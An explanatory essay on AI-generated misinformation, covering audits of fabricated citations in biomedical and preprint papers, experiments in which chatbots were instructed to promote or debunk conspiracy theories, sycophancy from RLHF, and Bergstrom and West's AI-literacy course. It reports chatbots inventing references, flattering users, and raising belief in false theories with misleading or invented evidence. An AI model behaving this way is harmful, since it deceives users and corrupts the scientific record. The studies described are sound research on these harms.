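When the software called a reference fabricated, human reviewers who checked a sample agreed 91% of the time. They didn't measure how many fakes it missed. The audit also doesn't prove that chatbots wrote the fakes. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz's team acknowledged that paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in which journals the archive indexes may have contributed. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, which looks more like carelessness than wholesale fraud.

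Topaz told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, that he began the audit after a journal queried a reference in one of his own papers. He said an AI tool had added the reference while he was using it to polish the text.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on 111 million references from PubMed Central and the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Some references match no database because they contain typing errors or cite obscure sources, but the share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022. The researchers measured how far that share has since risen and attributed the excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds mostly social science. Projecting to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932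 fabricated citations in 2025.

The two audits differ widely on the number of fabricated citations. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. Much of the gap is probably due to how Topaz's team used PubMed numbers. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the team could detect a fake only if it was listed with another paper's number. The rest would be among the 23% of references that the team set aside. Zhao's estimate, in turn, may include some unmatched references that no chatbot produced. The increase is much more certain than either total because it appears in both audits.

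Like the Chomsky quotation, the fabricated citations tend to use well-known names, which a language model is more likely to produce. Zhao and colleagues matched the names in fabricated arXiv citations to real researchers where they could, and found that those researchers had 58% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real references. Naddaf and Quill describe references that combine real authors, a real journal and plausible page numbers to cite a paper that doesn't exist.

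### Brandolini's law and the falling cost of bullshit

The argument that all this will get worse rests on Brandolini's law. In their second lesson, Bergstrom and West describe how much work it used to take to produce bullshit. Posting to a hundred social media accounts took a propagandist an afternoon, a disingenuous opinion piece took a day or two, and a convincing fake scientific paper could take a month and a lot of expertise. They write that a language model can do any of these in seconds, while cleaning up "remains as expensive as ever".

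Suppose an opinion piece takes a full working day (480 minutes) to write and ten times as long to refute. If a chatbot cuts the writing to one minute and the refutation still takes 4,800 minutes, refuting the piece takes 4,800 times as long as writing it. Someone who used to write one piece in a day can now produce 480, and refuting them all would take about 19 years of full-time work.

West had made the same argument alone in the spring of 2023, in the KNKX interview where he called the models "B.S.-ers at scale". He thought the speed, volume and price of the garbage were new. He feared easier scams, and also that fake comments on proposed policies would leave fact-checkers and journalists struggling to tell which commenters were real. In his lecture that October, he added that propagandists could now cheaply tailor videos to particular audiences.

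The ratio overstates how much refutation is needed. If the 480 pieces all make the same claim, one good refutation may answer them all, and pieces that nobody reads don't need an answer. West's example of public comment is stronger than the opinion piece, because officials are supposed to consider the comments they receive.

Software has made fabricated citations easier to find, so the claim that cleaning up takes as much work as ever is out of date for that part of the job. Naddaf and Quill report that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and passed 9,000 to people for checking, so software did almost 99% of the sorting. It is harder to catch a real paper cited for something it doesn't say, and Zhao and colleagues note that there is still no reliable software for this. Acting on what the software finds is also harder.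 Topaz's team found that publishers had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Bove.

### Whether AI also makes refutation cheaper

In their instructor guide, Bergstrom and West suggest asking students whether generative AI could be good at cleaning up bullshit. They leave that question more open there than in their second lesson. Costello and colleagues have the best evidence on that question.

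They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory that he or she was unsure about and rated belief in it from 0 to 100. The participant then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue either for the theory or against it, and rated it again. Nearly all the theories were false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and belief changed by these amounts on average:

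| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, one conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy about as much as one conversation increased it, which contradicts the idea that refutation has to take ten times as much effort. Participants also rated the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and its arguments as stronger, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the truth is naturally more persuasive.

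The third row is more encouraging. Instructing the chatbots to be accurate left the debunking chatbot's effect almost unchanged and reduced the other chatbot's effect by about two-thirds. The remaining effect came largely from true facts that the model had selected to mislead, which a fact-checker can't flag by checking each one separately.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when instructed to promote it. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points, so developers can evidently build a model that resists being used this way.

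Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, participants whom the chatbot had persuaded to believe a theory learned that it had misled them, then had a second conversation in which it rebutted its own false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

West's side can still reasonably reply that the researchers knew exactly whom the chatbot had misled and about what, and had those people in front of them minutes later. Outside an experiment, someone has to find the people who were misled and persuade them to talk to a machine that contradicts them. AI has made refutations much easier to write, but it doesn't obviously help with either of those steps.

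The experiments also have little bearing on the two harms that West named in 2023. A scammer can make thousands of attempts with little effort and needs only a few victims, so he doesn't have to win an argument with most people. And an agency that receives 100,000 machine-written comments needs to know which comments came from real people, but refuting a comment doesn't show whether a person wrote it.

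## Why people trust chatbot answers, and what West advises

Invented facts do more harm when readers don't check them, and many people now get facts from chatbots. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots. About 42% of those users, or roughly one adult in five, searched for information with them. West and Bergstrom think people trust the answers too much, and they give most of their explanation in the joint course.

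### Why a chatbot seems believable

In *Turing Tests and Bullshit Benchmarks*, the third lesson, Bergstrom and West write that people tend to assume a chatbot thinks because, until recently, anything that could hold a conversation could also think. This is an example of the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA was simple, but its developer, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote in 1976 that very short exposures to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in otherwise normal people". Bergstrom and West argue that companies strengthen the effect by how they present their models, for example in a chat window.

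RLHF training rewards answers that people like, which leads chatbots to flatter users. Bergstrom and West expect a chatbot to call a question great and almost never to complain that it has just explained the point. A model that has learned to agree may also confirm a user's mistake and make the user more confident in it.

In the third lesson, Bergstrom and West also claim that the less people know about a subject, the more credible they find a language model's answers on it. Because a model has learned the jargon of many professions, they think ChatGPT could at least convince surgeons that it was an expert radiologist. They cite no study of this. They do cite a study from the *Journal of Marketing*, but it found that people who know less about AI are more likely to use it, because it seems magical to them. Ignorance of AI is different from ignorance of the subject, since a tax lawyer may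 know nothing about language models and still spot a wrong answer about tax.

The claim is plausible anyway, because it usually takes knowledge to notice an error. But expertise only partly protects people. In the eighth lesson, *Poisonous Mushrooms and Doggie Passports*, Bergstrom and West mention a study in which radiologists' diagnoses got much worse when they worked with an inaccurate AI.

Their last explanation is that AI summaries make lateral reading harder. Lateral reading means judging a page by leaving it to find out who wrote, published and funded it. A list of search results makes this fairly easy because it names several publishers and links to them, while an AI summary puts everything into one paragraph in one voice. Bergstrom and West cite a 2025 Pew study in which people who got an AI summary from Google clicked on its sources only 1% of the time.

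That figure is enough to support the argument, because it shows that hardly anyone checks a summary by following its links. It doesn't show that the other 99% believed what they read. Some will have opened the ordinary results further down the page, and others were probably looking up something trivial.

### Experiments on trust and knowledge

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a chattier style makes people more willing to believe false answers. McVerry (2026) describes the study for Penn State, where Sundar works, in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The researchers varied how conversational the chatbot was. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set, received false information, and rated the chatbot's credibility.

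The more conversational version made the false information seem more credible, even when it was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants got a warning or a way to check the answer. One group saw only a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong. A second group could click a button that checked the answer against evidence, a third had to click it before going on, and a fourth had no warning or button. The icon alone didn't help, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice did so. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, but that can't explain an effect among people who had to click.

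This supports Bergstrom and West's point about conversation, although asking a single question from a prepared set is very different from using a chatbot for months. Trust may also be a poor guide to accuracy. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that participants reported more trust in AI after the chatbot had argued for a conspiracy than after it had argued against one.

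In these studies, though, the researchers set up chatbots to mislead people. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) let chatbots answer normally. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and one member works at Anthropic, which made one of the chatbots.

The team randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to research political issues with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or an internet search engine. The issues were climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy, and each participant researched two of them. Before and after the research, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four issues on a seven-point scale. The two issues they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

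Research helped people tell true statements from false ones by about the same amount whether they used chatbots or search. In the team's statistical model, the benefit of research was 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval is wider than the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so they found no difference but didn't quite rule out a small one. Chatbot users finished sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for search users.

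Another experiment, with 1,711 people, is harder to reconcile with the worry about sycophancy. The researchers told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing view or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Compared with ordinary GPT-4o, neither instruction had a detectable effect on what people believed afterwards. The experiment tested one short session on familiar issues, so it doesn't show that flattery is harmless over time. But Bergstrom and West offer no comparable evidence that flattery distorts people's beliefs about facts.

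The Penn State and UK results are compatible, because people who tend to believe a chatbot will learn from its correct answers and be misled by its errors. The UK participants asked about issues that people have written about extensively, where a model is most likely to be right. Luettgau and colleagues also note that they studied one country and one election cycle, and that they didn't test the newest chatbots, which can usually search the web. Even so, their result counts against the ninth lesson's conclusion that language models are generally the wrong tool for finding information. It fits better with the eighth lesson's advice, which depends on what the user is asking and why.

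### West's advice to users

In his October 2023 lecture, West asked his audience to be amazed, scared, critical and practical. According to the UW Information School, he compared AI to a magic show, which he enjoys even though he knows there is a trick. West said he was spending most of his time on being critical, which meant asking about the technology's limits and its harm to society. He thought teachers also had to be practical and find ways to adapt.

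The comparison with magic is useful because people can enjoy a trick without believing it. But if the *Journal of Marketing* study is right, a sense of magic also makes people more willing to use AI, so they need to follow their amazement with criticism, as West advises.

He had given more everyday advice on KNKX that spring. He said people should slow down when something sounds too good to be true, stirs their emotions or confirms what they already think, and should investigate a little before sharing it. His slogan was "Think more, share less". He didn't want people to become so cynical that they believed nothing, and he admitted that the right amount of skepticism is hard to specify.

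The slogan suits social media better than chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug may well act on the answer without ever sharing it. The eighth lesson fits that situation better. Bergstrom and West recommend language models for low-stakes questions, especially when the user can easily and safely check the answer. They advise against letting a model tell you what to do, but they think it can be very useful for suggesting what to try.

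Their example of a bad use for a chatbot is identifying wild mushrooms, where a mistake can poison a family and a beginner has no safe way to test the answer. Their example of a good use is taking a dog from the United States to Canada. They asked ChatGPT for the documents the dog needed and links to government sources, and it led them to a Canadian government page with the rules. They trusted the page rather than the chatbot. In both the course and their earlier book, they tell readers to trace a claim back to its source, which the chatbot made easier in this case.

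They used ChatGPT in a similar way to find a mathematical term they had forgotten. Bergstrom and West remembered that the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means belong to one family with a single parameter, but not what the family is called. ChatGPT answered "power mean", and they then looked that up elsewhere. For n positive numbers and a parameter p other than zero, the power mean is

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

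A reader can test this with the numbers 2 and 8. Setting p = 1 gives 5, the arithmetic mean, and p = −1 gives 3.2, the harmonic mean. As p gets close to zero, the result approaches 4, the geometric mean. A wrong name would have been easy to catch, and little depended on getting the name right.

The rule is sensible, but people can misjudge how easy something is to check. The eighth lesson of *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?* originally suggested asking a model for computer code and running it to see if it worked. In March 2025 a reader pointed out that code you don't understand can do damage when you run it. According to the changelog, the lesson then told users to read and understand the code first. Two professors who teach this subject missed the risk, so beginners are likely to miss similar ones.

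### The course's exercises

In one exercise from the instructor guide, students write possible uses of a language model on sticky notes and place them along a whiteboard from "terrible use" to "great use". Bergstrom and West tell teachers to spend the discussion on the notes in the middle, which describe uses that could be good or bad depending on the circumstances.

In a second sticky-note exercise, students sort writing tasks into three groups: those they should never give to a model, those they can give it freely, and those where it can help with the form but they must supply the content. An appeal against a parking ticket goes in the second group. A request to a professor about an internship goes in the third, because a model can help a student who doesn't know the etiquette but can't supply the student's reasons for applying.

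The example of what never to hand over comes from a Google advertisement in which a father has Gemini write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic sprinter. In *Authenticity*, Bergstrom and West object that the athlete would want a child's real enthusiasm, not perfect grammar. The letter could be free of errors and still be a bad use of a model. The parking appeal does need checking for accuracy, because a model might cite a rule that doesn't exist. In *Bullshit Machines for Bullshit Work*, they describe a safer way to use a model for the same chore, which is to ask it where on a city's website to file the appeal.

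The guide also explains how to run a classroom Turing test. An assistant outside the room has two five-minute text conversations with the class, writing the replies in one and pasting ChatGPT's replies into the other. The prompt tells ChatGPT to play a relaxed 19-year-old who rarely writes more than a few words at a time. The assistant types in a separate program so that a "user is typing" message doesn't reveal which replies come from a person. The class then votes on which conversation was with the person and which was with ChatGPT.

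The exercise should show students that fluent conversation is weak evidence of a mind. It is less relevant to trust in everyday answers, because people who ask ChatGPT about their health already know it is a machine, and many trust it anyway. In another exercise in the guide, which is closer to that problem, students ask a chatbot the same question several times, then change the wording or add typing errors, and compare the answers. Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, recommended much the same thing at a Seattle library event in April 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *TPL joins UW partners in hosting journalists* (2026), he thinks it helps "pierce that sense of infallibility" that people attribute to these systems.

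### In West's classroom and at Sedro-Woolley

West lets his own students use generative AI if they clearly disclose how they used it. He told his 2023 audience that this helps students see how the technology works and where it falls short. He also uses more written tests than he used to. He thinks people work out their thoughts by writing, so his biggest worry was that students were becoming "query engineers, not writers", according to the UW Information School.

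A disclosure rule depends on honesty, and software is a doubtful way to enforce it. The instructor guide suggests that classes read research showing AI detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. Supervised written tests avoid that problem but leave less room for long research essays.

Bergstrom and West make the same argument about learning in their joint course. In *Transforming Education?*, they write that out-of-class writing is dying and that teachers, themselves included, are struggling to adapt. They still think banning AI from the classroom altogether would be a mistake. They see some promise in using a chatbot to practice a foreign language, because factual errors matter less when the student is learning grammar. They are more skeptical about brainstorming, since psychologists have found that people who see one solution tend to come up with less creative ones.

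In 2025 the two began working with Linsey Kitchens, a teacher-librarian at Sedro-Woolley High School in Washington State, to adapt the lessons for younger students. Grass (2026) reports in *MisinfoDay brings Washington educators to UW* that this led to "Ageless Intelligence", a February 2026 event at which the students taught local senior citizens. Norris reports in *Teens & seniors swap tech skills and life skills* that the teenagers explained how AI takes information from reliable and unreliable sources, and that the seniors gave presentations on animal rescue and fixing a flat tire. Kitchens wanted to teach all ages because she had seen teenagers believe influencers who sold protein powder and older people fall for online scams.

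### Whether AI literacy teaching works

The adaptation shows that a school can use the material, but not that anyone who learned it judges chatbot answers better. The figures from MisinfoDay, a University of Washington program on misinformation, don't show this either. In survey results that Grass reports, 90% of participants highly recommended the center's events, and participants felt twice as confident about helping young people deal with complex information. Confidence is an odd measure of the chatbot course's success, since the course warns people about confident answers. Bergstrom presented the course at the March 2026 event, without West, but it was one session among many.

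A proper test would give students a mixture of true and false chatbot answers, and compare those who had taken the course with those who hadn't. The mixture matters because West himself worries about cynicism. Suppose there are ten true answers and ten false ones. A student who believes everything gets ten right. If a course teaches him to believe nothing, he still gets ten right, because he rejects the true answers along with the false ones. If all the answers were false, his score would go from zero to perfect, and the course would seem to have worked. The Penn State experiment has the same weakness. Its chatbot gave false information, so the results can't show whether the buttons also made people doubt true answers.

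In that experiment, clicking to check had an effect but a warning icon did not. A literacy lesson that only tells students to be careful may work no better than the icon, so the exercises in which they trace a source or catch a chatbot contradicting itself are probably the most valuable part of the course.

### Users, companies and governments

A common objection to AI literacy is that it makes users responsible for a problem that companies created. Horwitz said at the library event that companies all claim to prioritize responsible design, but "every financial incentive is running the opposite direction". Checking answers also takes time. Chatbot users in the UK experiment saved about two minutes over two research tasks, and reading a couple of sources could easily use that up. Bergstrom and West acknowledge this problem, writing that the whole point of replacing search engines with language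 models is to save people from having to think about sources.

West doesn't think literacy is enough, so the objection doesn't defeat his position. Besides watermarks and officials who understand the technology, he asked in the KNKX interview for ways to guarantee that the producers of content are who they claim to be, and for penalties for people who flood public discussion with fakes. In their lesson on pointless work, Bergstrom and West prefer consumer protection rules to having customers use AI agents to fight companies that make contracts hard to cancel. Similarly, one rule for a chatbot company may achieve more than asking millions of users to defend themselves.

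Watermarks and proof of identity are useful against impersonation and fake public comments. In the lesson *Democracy*, Bergstrom and West recall that US regulators received 22 million comments about internet rules in 2017, most of them fake. Investigators could spot the fakes because the senders reused the same messages thousands of times, whereas a language model can make each one different. But they also give the main argument against requiring proof of identity, which is that dissidents and persecuted minorities sometimes need to speak anonymously.

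Neither measure does much for someone who trusts a chatbot too much. That person already knows that a machine wrote the answer, and a watermark shows where a text came from, not whether it is true. A button like Liao and Sundar's would help such a user more, but only the company can build it into the chatbot. It would be harder to build than the experiment suggests, because the researchers knew in advance which claims were false and a company usually doesn't. It would also slow the product down. If Horwitz is right about the incentives, companies may not add such checks until someone requires them to. West's request for officials who understand the technology matters more for creating such a requirement than his request for watermarks.
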